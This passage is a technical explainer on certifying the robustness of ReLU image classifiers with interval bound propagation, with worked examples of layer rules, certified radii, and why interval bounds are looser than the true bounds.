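# Certifying Neural Networks with Interval Bounds: How It Works and How Tight the Certificates Are

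## What does it mean to certify a classifier against small changes?

A neural network that sorts images into classes can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for most people to notice. Certifying the network at an image means proving that no alteration up to a stated size changes the answer. Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs less computation than most other ways of attempting such a proof. It starts from a box, meaning one interval for each number in the input, and after each layer computes a new box that is sure to contain every value the layer could produce. The proof succeeds if the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout the last box. But the boxes tend to be larger than necessary, so IBP often fails to certify networks that are robust.

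### Scores, margins and the allowed change

The networks here are feed-forward ReLU classifiers. The input is a list of numbers that passes through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming list by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants, and applies the ReLU function max(0, z) to every entry, which turns negative values into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write a layer as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i). The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU and gives one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Training has already fixed the weights, so certification deals with a fully known function.

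A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of one other class. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the classifier is correct when all nine are positive.

A photograph of an airplane from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so it consists of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. With a perturbation radius of ε = 8/255, each number can change by at most 8 in either direction, independently of the others, so 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. If the network scores the picture 6.1 for "airplane" and 4.8 for "bird", the next-highest class, the smallest margin is 1.3. If some combination of these changes makes the "bird" score higher than the "airplane" score, the altered picture is an adversarial example.

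Researchers call such a rule about permitted changes a threat model. This one measures a change by the largest shift in any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), so the permitted inputs fill a box centred on the photograph. The rule is a convention, and a slight rotation of the picture would usually fall outside the box even if nobody noticed it.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, put the whole question as one minimisation. For an input x with correct class y, and f_i for the score of class i:

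m(ε) = the minimum, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and all rivals i ≠ y, of f_y(x′) − f_i(x′)

If m(ε) is positive, however small, no permitted change alters the answer. Increasing ε only adds inputs to the box, so m(ε) can never rise as ε grows. The guarantee therefore holds up to a single threshold, called the true radius.

There are too many possible inputs to try them all. Even if the values change only in whole steps, each of the airplane's 3,072 numbers has up to 17 options, which makes up to about 10^3,780 pictures. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) used 64-bit numbers and counted more than 10^1,154 images for a handwritten 8 in which only 84 pixels could change, and only by becoming brighter.

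A toy network shows what an exact answer looks like. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, both starting at 0, and two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). There are two classes, and the margin is 1 − h1 − h2. Each ReLU is either off (its output is zero) or on (it passes its input through), which leaves four cases, and in each of them the margin is a plain linear expression:

| h1 | h2 | Margin | Smallest value in the box |
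|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 − 2ε |
| off | on | 1 − x1 + x2 | 1 − 2ε |
| on | on | 1 − 2·x1 | 1 − 2ε |

So m(ε) = 1 − 2ε. The margin is positive for every ε below 1/2 and the two classes tie at ε = 1/2, so the true radius is 1/2. x2 cancels out in the last row because it adds to one hidden unit the same amount that it subtracts from the other.

### Attacks give a ceiling, proofs give a floor

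For networks of practical size the exact minimum is usually out of reach, and researchers close in on the true radius from two sides.

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. If the search succeeds at some ε, the true radius is smaller than that ε. In the toy network, the point (0.6, 0) gives h1 = h2 = 0.6 and a margin of −0.2, so the true radius is below 0.6. A failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists, even when the attack is strong. The usual strong attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts somewhere in the box, takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error, moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge, and repeats.

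Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example where PGD missed a misclassified image. They ran 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts on an image of a handwritten 8, using a small network that looked robust and ε = 0.1 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1). The network still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same box then found an image that the network classified as a two. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a failed attack, even a long one, doesn't prove that the box contains no misclassified images.

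A proof bounds the true radius from below, because if it succeeds at some ε, the radius is at least ε. Katz and colleagues found both upper and lower bounds with one solver, Reluplex, which either produces a counterexample or proves that none exists. They tested it on a 300-ReLU prototype network for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. At the first of five test points, Reluplex produced counterexamples at radii of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proofs at 0.025 and 0.01. The true radius there is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05, and repeatedly testing the midpoint would narrow that range.

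The certified radius is the largest ε at which a given method yields a proof. It depends on the method as well as the network, so two methods can certify very different radii for the same network and photograph, even though the true radius is the same.

A method is sound if it never certifies something false, so its certified radius never exceeds the true one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never certifies anything is sound. A complete method also decides every case, given enough time, so its certified radius can reach the true one. Reluplex is designed to be both sound and complete. IBP is sound but incomplete. When it fails to certify an input, either an adversarial example exists or the bounds were too loose, and the failure alone doesn't show which. According to Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*,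 loose bounds are a very common reason for failure in networks that had only ordinary training, and incomplete methods can verify just a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail.

A certificate covers one input. To describe a whole network, researchers report its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a method proves robust at a stated ε. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error rate of 67.96% for a network they had trained with IBP, which means a certified accuracy of 32.04%. They gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, used a looser calculation when time ran out, and counted every image still unresolved as a failure. Like a certified radius, the certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound. The true share of images on which the network is both correct and robust lies between it and the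 accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Katz and colleagues showed that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a counterexample exists, meaning an input in a permitted region that leads to an output in a forbidden one. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But finding one, or ruling all of them out, is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast in the worst case.

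The argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The goal of the puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy n clauses, each of which needs at least one of three statements to be true. If true is written as 1 and false as 0, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when at least one of the statements q1, q2 and q3 is true, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this for every clause and add up the results, and the total reaches n exactly when all clauses hold. A fast way to decide whether the total reaches n somewhere in the box of inputs between 0 and 1 would therefore give a fast way to solve every such puzzle.

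But network inputs are real numbers, so three statements that are each "one-third true" also satisfy a clause. Katz and colleagues tried to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) to be between 0 and δ, for a tiny δ. However, x = 1/2 gives exactly 0 and passes. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out this error and fixed the encoding. They also repaired a gap in the other half of the proof, so the original claim still holds. That half started by guessing a counterexample, without showing that one exists with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is on or off, which leaves a linear problem that standard linear programming solves in polynomial time.

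The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of on/off combinations of the ReLUs, which doubles with each ReLU added. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The toy network has four combinations, while a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300, about 2 × 10^90.

Restricting the network's shape does little to make the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that it stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it remains NP-complete for networks only four units wide, if they can be deep.

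NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real instances can be easier. Reluplex left many of the 300 ReLUs in the aircraft networks unsplit because large parts of the search were unnecessary. But at one test point, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1. That was for a single input to a network far smaller than typical image classifiers. Complete methods have improved a great deal since 2017, but Kaulen and colleagues report that hard instances often remain infeasible within a reasonable computing budget.

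Over-approximation avoids the explosion by computing a larger set with a simpler shape that contains the exact set of outputs the permitted inputs can produce. If every margin is positive throughout the larger set, every margin is positive in the exact set as well. However, the larger set may include outputs the network can never produce, and a few of those are enough to make the proof fail. People accept this looseness because the method takes little computation. With boxes as the simple shape, it takes about as much as two ordinary passes through the network, according to Gowal and colleagues.

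### Where interval bounds come from

Interval arithmetic is much older than its use on neural networks. Teruo Sunaga developed rules for calculating with intervals instead of single numbers in a master's thesis at the University of Tokyo, and published them in *Theory of an interval algebra and its application to numerical analysis* (1958). According to Anguelov and Markov's *60th Anniversary of the Seminal Paper on Interval Analysis and Computations* (2018), Sunaga also rounded the ends of each interval in fixed directions so that a computer's rounding errors could not push the true value out. Ramon Moore, an American mathematician then at Lockheed, also conceived of interval analysis in 1958 and made it a field with the book *Interval Analysis* (1966). In the memorial *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016), Eldon Hansen and Bill Walster recall that Moore readily admitted that the interval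 version of Gaussian elimination, the textbook way to solve linear equations, gave bounds that were much too wide.

Researchers have applied interval analysis to neural networks for several purposes. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994) used a form of it to extract if-then rules from trained networks. *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder, 2009) used intervals to find a network's best output with guaranteed bounds. The method encountered a version of Moore's problem, in which interval arithmetic does not account for two quantities depending on the same input.

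In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) sought to prove a network safe by showing that its output could never leave a given range. The network predicted the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from six joint angles. They replaced it with an interval version that was certain to cover all its outputs. When the interval version broke the limit but the real network did not, they made the intervals finer and tried again. The arm's safe range was 0.35 metres either side of centre. They found that the real network violated this limit and wider ones up to 0.55 metres. After eleven rounds of refinement, they proved that its output stayed within 0.575 metres of centre.

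This approach is based on abstract interpretation, a theory from program analysis in which a program is run on descriptions of whole sets of values. Gehr and colleagues applied it to image classifiers in 2018 with their analyser AI2, which handled convolutional networks of 53,000 neurons. AI2 could use boxes or more flexible shapes, and it proved substantially more properties with slanted shapes called zonotopes than with boxes.

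On that evidence, boxes looked like the weak option. Two other papers from 2018, one by Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev and the other by Gowal and colleagues, used the bounds during training, so that a network learns weights for which the bounds are useful. Speed matters far more in training than in a single proof, because training recomputes the bounds at every step.

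## How is a box pushed through a network, and how does a radius come out?

For each type of layer, IBP has a rule that turns the incoming box into the outgoing one. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues set out the rules for the usual layers, and researchers still use them in the same form. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) repeats the formulas and describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

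### The first box

We can describe an interval fully by its lower end l and upper end u, or by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2. At the input, the centres are the pixel values of the image, and every radius equals the perturbation radius ε.

An easy way to shrink the input box is to exclude pixel values darker than black or brighter than white, which no image contains. The tutorial notebook *Certification of Robustness using Intervals* does this by clipping the box to [0, 1] before the first layer. With ε = 0.1, a black pixel then has the interval [0, 0.1] instead of [−0.1, 0.1], so its centre moves to 0.05 and its radius falls to 0.05. The later rules work for any box, including one that is not centred on the image. The notebook also tries a one-sided box in which nearly white pixels may rise to full white while all other pixels stay fixed.

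### Layers with fixed weights

An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants. One of its outputs has the form

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each input xⱼ lies within rⱼ of its centre μⱼ, so it equals μⱼ + dⱼ for some dⱼ between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Substituting this gives

y = (w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + b) + (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

The first bracket is the layer's output at the centre of the box. In the second bracket, the term wⱼdⱼ is largest when dⱼ has the same sign as wⱼ and is as big as the box allows, which makes the term |wⱼ|rⱼ. The coordinates of a box vary independently, so all the terms can reach their largest values at the same point. They can all reach their smallest values at the opposite corner. For the whole layer, with weight matrix W, this means:

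- new centre = Wμ + b
- new radius = |W|r

Here |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed. The constants b move the box without widening it.

For example, let y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, with x₁ in [1, 3] and x₂ in [0, 2]. The input centres are 2 and 1, and both radii are 1. The new centre is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 and the new radius is 3 + 2 = 5, so y lies in [0, 10].

The ends of the intervals lead to the same answer. A positive weight turns a low input into a low output, while a negative weight turns a high input into a low output. So let W⁺ hold the positive weights and W⁻ the sizes of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, which makes W = W⁺ − W⁻. Then:

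- new lower end = W⁺l − W⁻u + b
- new upper end = W⁺u − W⁻l + b

In the example, the lower end is 3·1 − 2·2 + 1 = 0 and the upper end is 3·3 − 2·0 + 1 = 10. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses this version in its verification software. But this version needs four matrix multiplications, while the centre and radius need two, so Gowal and colleagues prefer the centre and radius for affine layers.

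Given the incoming box, the interval for each output is as small as possible. The box that combines all the outputs can still be too large, because two outputs may reach their extremes at different inputs.

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. It is an affine layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat, so the same rule applies. A program can run the ordinary convolution on the centres, then run it on the radii with the absolute values of the filter's weights and without the constant. If those absolute values add up to 2, a radius of 0.01 at every pixel becomes 0.02. Average pooling, which replaces each patch of values with its mean, is also affine. Its new lower and upper ends are the means of the patch's lower and upper ends.

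### Activation functions

ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input increases, so the smallest input gives the smallest output and the largest input gives the largest. Each of these functions f therefore maps the interval [l, u] to [f(l), f(u)].

A ReLU leaves an interval with no negative values unchanged and maps an interval with no positive values to [0, 0]. If an interval [l, u] contains both negative and positive values, the output interval is [0, u], so [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3]. The ReLU is then called unstable, because some inputs in the box may switch it on and others may switch it off.

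These rules need the two ends of the interval, while the faster affine rule needs the centre and radius. A typical implementation converts between the two forms at every layer, which takes little time compared with the matrix multiplications.

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each patch. Raising an input never lowers the result, so the new interval runs from the largest lower end to the largest upper end. For example, the intervals [1, 4] and [2, 3] give [2, 4].

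For a function that may decrease instead, *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) evaluates both ends and takes the smaller value as the lower bound and the larger as the upper bound. That isn't enough for functions that go down and then up again. SiLU, which multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid, is about −0.24 at −2 and exactly 0 at 0, but it dips to about −0.28 in between. An interval computed from the ends alone would miss the dip, and a certificate that relied on that interval could be false, so a sound rule also has to check the lowest point.

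### From the last box to the margins

After the last layer, there is one interval for each class's score. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the proof succeeds if the lower end for the correct class is above the upper end for every other class. For example, if two classes have intervals of [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4], the second always scores higher. If the second interval is [0.15, 0.4] instead, the two overlap and the proof fails.

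This comparison can fail to certify a box even when the correct class wins throughout it, because it compares the lowest score of the correct class with the highest score of the rival, even if no single input produces both. Suppose the last layer receives one number a in [1, 2] and outputs scores of 2a for the correct class and a for the rival. The separate intervals are [2, 4] and [1, 2], so the lower bound on the margin is 2 − 2 = 0, which isn't enough for a certificate. But the actual margin is 2a − a = a, which is at least 1.

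Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss by merging the last affine layer with the margin. Let z be the list of values entering that layer, and let w_y and w_i be the weights for the correct class y and the rival i. Then

margin = (w_y − w_i)·z + (b_y − b_i)

The merged margin is a single affine expression, so the affine rule gives it a radius of |w_y − w_i|·r. Subtracting two separate score intervals would give a radius of (|w_y| + |w_i|)·r, which is never smaller. In the example, a has radius 0.5, so the margin has radius 0.5 in the merged form and 1.5 in the separate form. Both intervals are centred at 1.5.

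With ten classes, the merged layer has nine rows, one for each rival class, and needs about as much computation as the original layer. If the classifier has no hidden layers, merging makes the lower bound on each margin exact. In deeper networks, it removes only the looseness that comes from the last layer.

### The toy network, layer by layer

The toy network has hidden units h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). Its margin, 1 − h1 − h2, is already in merged form.

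Both inputs have centre 0 and radius ε. The first layer's weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), all have absolute value 1, so both weighted sums have centre 0 and radius 2ε. Both ReLUs are unstable for every positive ε, and each maps [−2ε, 2ε] to [0, 2ε]. Adding the two hidden units gives [0, 4ε], so the margin lies in [1 − 4ε, 1].

| Quantity | Interval | At ε = 0.2 | At ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | [−ε, ε] | [−0.2, 0.2] | [−0.3, 0.3] |
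| x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 | [−2ε, 2ε] | [−0.4, 0.4] | [−0.6, 0.6] |
| h1 and h2 | [0, 2ε] | [0, 0.4] | [0, 0.6] |
| h1 + h2 | [0, 4ε] | [0, 0.8] | [0, 1.2] |
| Margin | [1 − 4ε, 1] | [0.2, 1] | [−0.2, 1] |

The IBP lower bound on the margin is 1 − 4ε. At ε = 0.2 the bound is 0.2, so IBP certifies the prediction. At ε = 0.3 it is −0.2, so the proof fails. The bound is positive exactly when ε is below 1/4, so the IBP radius is 1/4, half the true radius of 1/2.

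### Why a certificate holds for every permitted input

A rule for a layer is sound if, whenever the values entering the layer lie in the incoming box, the values leaving it lie in the outgoing box. The affine and activation rules are sound because each takes the smallest and largest output that the incoming box allows.

Soundness for the whole network follows by induction over the layers. The first box contains every permitted input x′. If the values x′ produces after layer k − 1 lie in that layer's box, then the values after layer k lie in the next box, because the rule for layer k is sound. Every margin of x′ therefore lies in its final interval. If all these intervals are above zero, the network classifies every permitted input correctly. The argument assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors need separate treatment.

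The same induction works for networks whose layers branch and rejoin, as long as the program handles each operation after the ones that feed into it. Using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, George and colleagues proved this version for networks built from a supported set of operations.

George and colleagues also wrote a checker for boxes computed by other software. It recomputes each box from the boxes before it and accepts a claimed box only if it contains the recomputed one. A claimed box that is larger than necessary passes because it is still sound. Anyone relying on the certificate therefore doesn't need to trust the software that produced it. In one test on a linear classifier for 8 × 8 images of digits, they exported bounds for ε = 0.02 and had Lean check them. The classifier was correct on 349 of 360 test images, and the checker confirmed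 that 318 were robust, taking an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image.

### Skip connections and products

In a residual network, a skip connection carries a layer's input past the next few layers and adds it to their output. The interval rule for addition adds the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives the example [1, 5] + [100, 200] = [101, 205]. The result is sound, but the rule ignores that both parts depend on the same input.

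Some networks multiply two quantities that both vary, as the attention layers in language models do. Multiplying their intervals end by end can fail when some ends are negative. For example, [−1, 1] times [−3, −2] would give a lower end of 3 and an upper end of −2, which is not an interval. The textbook's rule computes all four products of the ends, here 3, 2, −3 and −2, and takes the smallest and largest, which gives [−3, 3]. This is exact for a single pair of independent quantities.

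Lorenz and colleagues needed products throughout the network, because they wanted guarantees that hold even if someone has tampered with the training data. Different versions of the data lead to different weights, so every weight becomes an interval too. Taking the smallest and largest of four products for every pair of entries doesn't fit the fast matrix multiplication that graphics processors provide. They therefore used a rule known as Rump's algorithm, which works on whole matrices. For matrices with centres m_A and m_B and radii r_A and r_B, it gives:

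- centre of the product = m_A·m_B
- radius of the product = (|m_A| + r_A)·r_B + r_A·|m_B|

Rump's formula can give a wider interval than necessary. The product of two independent quantities in [1, 3] lies in [1, 9], but the formula gives centre 4 and radius 5, so the interval is [−1, 9].

The same type of rule appears in recent work on Mamba, a language model architecture that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running state. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, write the update of one state entry as h_t = a_t·h_{t−1} + u_t. The network computes the decay a_t from the text, so a change in the text alters both factors of the product. If the old state has centre c and radius r, the new state has:

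- centre = a_c·c + u_c
- radius = a_hi·r + a_r·|c| + u_r

Here a_c, a_r and a_hi are the centre, radius and upper end of the decay, while u_c and u_r are the centre and radius of the added term. Xie and Alanwar showed that this radius exceeds the exact one by a_r times the smaller of r and |c|. For example, if the decay lies in [0.5, 1], the old state lies in [1, 3] and u_t = 0, the exact new interval is [0.5, 3], but the rule gives [0, 3]. When the perturbation is small, the excess is a product of two small numbers, so it shrinks faster than the box. The computation per token does not grow with the length of the text.

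### Searching for the largest certified ε

A single IBP run shows whether the proof works at one value of ε, so finding the certified radius takes repeated runs at different values. The simplest method is to increase ε in steps until the proof fails. A faster method relies on the boxes growing steadily as ε increases.

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) proved in *Adaptive Certified Training* that, in feed-forward networks with non-decreasing activations, each box at a smaller ε lies inside the corresponding box at a larger ε, from the input through to the margins. A larger ε lowers every lower end of the input box and raises every upper end. In the affine rule, the new upper end is W⁺u − W⁻l + b, which cannot fall when u rises and l falls. By the same reasoning, the new lower end cannot rise. A non-decreasing activation preserves this order. Clipping the pixels doesn't change the result,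 since a clipped input box never shrinks as ε grows.

The lower bound on the smallest margin therefore changes continuously and never rises as ε grows. At ε = 0 the box is a single point and the bound equals the network's actual margin, which is positive if the network classifies the image correctly. As ε increases, the bound stays positive up to some threshold, above which the proof always fails.

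Bisection finds the threshold by keeping one ε at which the proof succeeded and a larger one at which it failed. It tests the midpoint, replaces one of the two values according to the result, and repeats. In the toy network, a search between 0 and 1 first tries 0.5, which fails, and then 0.25, which also fails because the lower bound there is exactly zero. The next midpoints, 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.21875, all succeed. After ten runs the largest successful value is about 0.249, and after twenty the two values are about one millionth apart.

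Each successful run is a certificate. The proof at ε = 0.1875 covers every change up to 0.1875, whatever happens in the other runs. Stopping the search early therefore gives a radius that is smaller than necessary but still valid. The fact that the boxes grow with ε matters only because it guarantees that once a run fails, no run at a larger ε would succeed.

Nurlanov and colleagues used Brent's method, which also uses each bound's distance from zero. It usually needed two to four iterations to reach an absolute tolerance of one millionth. Such a method may return an estimate slightly above the threshold, so the safe value to report is the largest ε at which a run succeeded.

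The search is practical because each run takes little computation. An ordinary pass through an affine layer needs one matrix multiplication, while IBP needs two, one for the centres and one for the radii. IBP also evaluates each activation function twice instead of once. Each run therefore takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes, and twenty steps of bisection take about as much as classifying the image forty times. According to *Certification of Robustness using Intervals*, zonotopes, the slanted shapes that AI2 also used, can grow to hundreds of times the size, especially in memory.

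The search was fast enough that Nurlanov and colleagues could also run it for each image during training. With two iterations of Brent's method, a training step was about 3.3 times slower than in standard IBP training. They also measured the average IBP radius over the CIFAR-10 test images, capping each radius at 8.8/255. The average was 41% of that cap for a network trained with IBP and 0.0002% for a network with ordinary training. But the IBP-trained network classified only 49% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 92% for the other network.

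## Why is the certified radius smaller than the true one, and by how much?

IBP certifies the toy network only up to a radius of 1/4, although the network's answer stays the same for every change below 1/2. The gap comes from using boxes between the layers. A box gives the range of each value but not which values can occur together, so the next layer's bounds have to cover combinations that no permitted input produces. This happens even though each rule gives the smallest possible intervals for the box it receives.

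*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this makes the computed intervals too wide: the dependency problem and the wrapping effect.

### The dependency problem

If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0. But interval subtraction gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1], because it treats the two uses of x as if they could take different values.

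*Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer example. It adds 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z, where x, y and z each lie in [−1, 1]. The x and y terms cancel, so the sum is 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3]. Interval arithmetic bounds the two expressions separately, by [−2, 4] and [−3, 5], and then adds the intervals to get [−5, 9], which is seven times as wide as the true range.

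In both examples, simplifying the formula before inserting the intervals removes the problem. Merging the last layer of a network with the margin works for the same reason. But there is usually a ReLU between two affine layers, and an expression like ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) doesn't reduce to a weighted sum of x1 and x2.

Dependency can also loosen the bounds within a single activation function such as SiLU, which multiplies x by its sigmoid. For x in [−1, 1], the sigmoid lies in [0.27, 0.73], and multiplying the two intervals gives [−0.73, 0.73]. The actual range is [−0.27, 0.73], because the sigmoid is only 0.27 when x is −1.

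Dependency also affects verification methods that work with a network's slopes instead of its values. Zhou and colleagues describe a ReLU network that outputs 0 for every input, so its slope is 0 everywhere. But at an input of 0, each ReLU has a kink, where the calculation has to allow any slope from 0 to 1. Subtracting one of these intervals from another gives [−1, 1] for the network's slope, even though the true slope is 0.

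### The wrapping effect

Wrapping means replacing a set that isn't a box with a box around it. The box can contain points outside the original set even if the interval for every coordinate is exact.

The permitted inputs of the toy network fill a square with corners at (±ε, ±ε). The first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, which turns this square into a diamond with corners at (2ε, 0), (0, 2ε), (−2ε, 0) and (0, −2ε). Each output ranges over exactly [−2ε, 2ε], so the intervals from IBP could not be smaller. But together the two intervals form a square box with an area of 16ε², while the diamond has an area of 8ε², so no permitted input reaches half of the box.

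The certified radius is smaller than the true one because IBP's bounds include the corner (2ε, 2ε). Both sums equal 2ε only if x1 = 2ε and x2 = 0, which is twice as far out as the perturbation radius allows. At ε = 1/4, IBP therefore fails because of an input at distance 1/2, where the two classes actually tie.

The ReLUs cut off the negative parts of the diamond and leave a triangle, where h1 and h2 are nonnegative and sum to at most 2ε. The IBP box is the square [0, 2ε] × [0, 2ε], again with twice the area. The true maximum of h1 + h2 is 2ε, while IBP allows 4ε, so IBP certifies only half the true radius.

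The dependency problem also explains this loss. When both hidden units are on, x2 cancels from their sum, but a box bounds each unit separately and so misses the cancellation. In a layered network, wrapping at one layer often causes a dependency problem at the next.

The ReLUs do not cause this looseness. Without them, the sum would be 2·x1, which lies in [−2ε, 2ε], and IBP would still give an interval twice as wide, [−4ε, 4ε].

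### How the loss compounds with depth

A deeper network encloses its values in a new box after every layer, and each box starts from the excess in the one before. To isolate this effect, take a linear layer with two inputs and two outputs:

- z1 = (x1 + x2)/√2
- z2 = (x1 − x2)/√2

This layer reflects the plane without changing any distances. It turns an upright square into one tilted by 45 degrees, and a second identical layer restores the original square. After any even number of these layers, the outputs equal the inputs.

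IBP replaces the diamond with a larger upright square, so it never rotates the diamond back. The absolute weights in each row sum to 2/√2 = √2, so the box's half-width grows by a factor of √2 at every layer.

| Layers | True half-width | IBP half-width | True divided by IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41ε | 1.41ε | 1 |
| 2 | ε | 2ε | 0.5 |
| 4 | ε | 4ε | 0.25 |
| 10 | ε | 32ε | 0.031 |
| 20 | ε | 1024ε | 0.001 |

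A single layer gives the exact interval for each output, so these widths have no slack after one layer. Suppose the margin after 20 layers is 1 − z1. Since z1 then equals x1, the true radius is 1, but IBP certifies only 1/1024.

In two dimensions, a 45-degree rotation enlarges the IBP box the most. Krukowski and colleagues worked out how much the box grows in n dimensions if every layer is a random orthogonal map, meaning a rotation or reflection that preserves all distances. Each row of such a matrix is n random numbers whose squares add up to 1. For large n, the average absolute value of an entry is about √(2/(πn)), so the absolute values in a row add up to about √(2n/π). The box's width grows by about that factor at every layer.

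The smallest possible box grows by the same factor only once, because a composition of orthogonal maps is itself orthogonal. With n = 100, the factor is about 8, so after five layers the smallest box is about 8 times as wide as the input box, while the IBP box is about 32,000 times as wide. Krukowski and colleagues don't see this as an artificial worst case, because they regard orthogonal layers as a natural starting point for a deep network.

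### Propagation tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied the loss in deep linear networks, which consist of weight matrices W₁, W₂, …, W_L with no activations between them. A single matrix could replace the whole network, so there is little practical reason to build one. But the smallest possible box is easy to calculate:

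- radius of the smallest possible box = |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁|ε
- radius of the IBP box = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂||W₁|ε

Here ε is a column vector whose entries all equal the perturbation radius. Both boxes have the same centre. For the smallest box, we multiply the matrices first, so positive and negative terms can cancel, and then take the absolute value of each entry. IBP takes the absolute values in each matrix before multiplying, so no terms can cancel.

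The toy network's first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the margin gives both hidden units a weight of −1. Without the ReLUs, the product of the two layers is (−2, 0), so the true radius of the margin's interval is 2ε. If we remove the minus signs from both layers before multiplying, the product is (2, 2) and the radius is 4ε.

Mao and colleagues define propagation tightness, τ, separately for each output:

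τ = width of the smallest possible interval / width of the IBP interval

A value of 1 means IBP is exact for that output, and a value near 0 means the true interval covers almost none of the IBP interval. For the toy network's margin, τ is 2ε/(4ε) = 1/2. With the ReLUs, the true interval is [1 − 2ε, 1] and the IBP interval is [1 − 4ε, 1], so τ is still 1/2.

In a linear network with two classes, the radius that IBP certifies is exactly τ times the true radius. The exact and IBP lower bounds on the margin are equal at ε = 0 and both decrease linearly with ε, but the IBP bound decreases 1/τ times as fast. In a ReLU network, τ is only a rough guide to the ratio of the two radii, because τ can change with ε and a certificate needs only the lower end of the interval.

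Doubling all the weights makes both boxes larger by the same factor, so τ doesn't change. The width of the output box therefore doesn't measure how accurate IBP is.

Putting a box around the margins loses no precision. Mao and colleagues proved that the smallest such box is enough to decide every case, because its lower ends are the exact minimum margins. A certificate can fail because of the box around the hidden values. In one of their examples, a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1 always favours the correct class by at least 0.3, but the IBP lower bound on the margin is −0.6, so IBP cannot certify it.

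### When are the boxes exact?

An input affects an output through every hidden unit that connects them, and each of these paths contributes the product of its two weights. The network adds up these products, so positive and negative ones offset each other. IBP adds up their absolute values instead, which gives a total of greater size unless all the nonzero products have the same sign.

In a two-layer linear network, IBP is therefore exact for every input box if and only if no input-output pair has path products of opposite signs. In the toy network, x1 satisfies this condition because both of its path products are −1. The path products for x2 are −1 and +1, which cancel, so x2 has no effect on the output, but IBP still counts 2ε for it.

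Non-negative weights always meet the condition, but they aren't necessary. Mao and colleagues found that the condition is still very restrictive. In a network with no zero weights, four combined weights connect any two inputs to any two outputs. If IBP is exact, each combined weight has the same sign as the corresponding path product through any one hidden unit. The product of the four path products through that unit contains each of the unit's four weights twice, so it is a square and must be positive. The signs of any three combined weights therefore determine the sign of the fourth.

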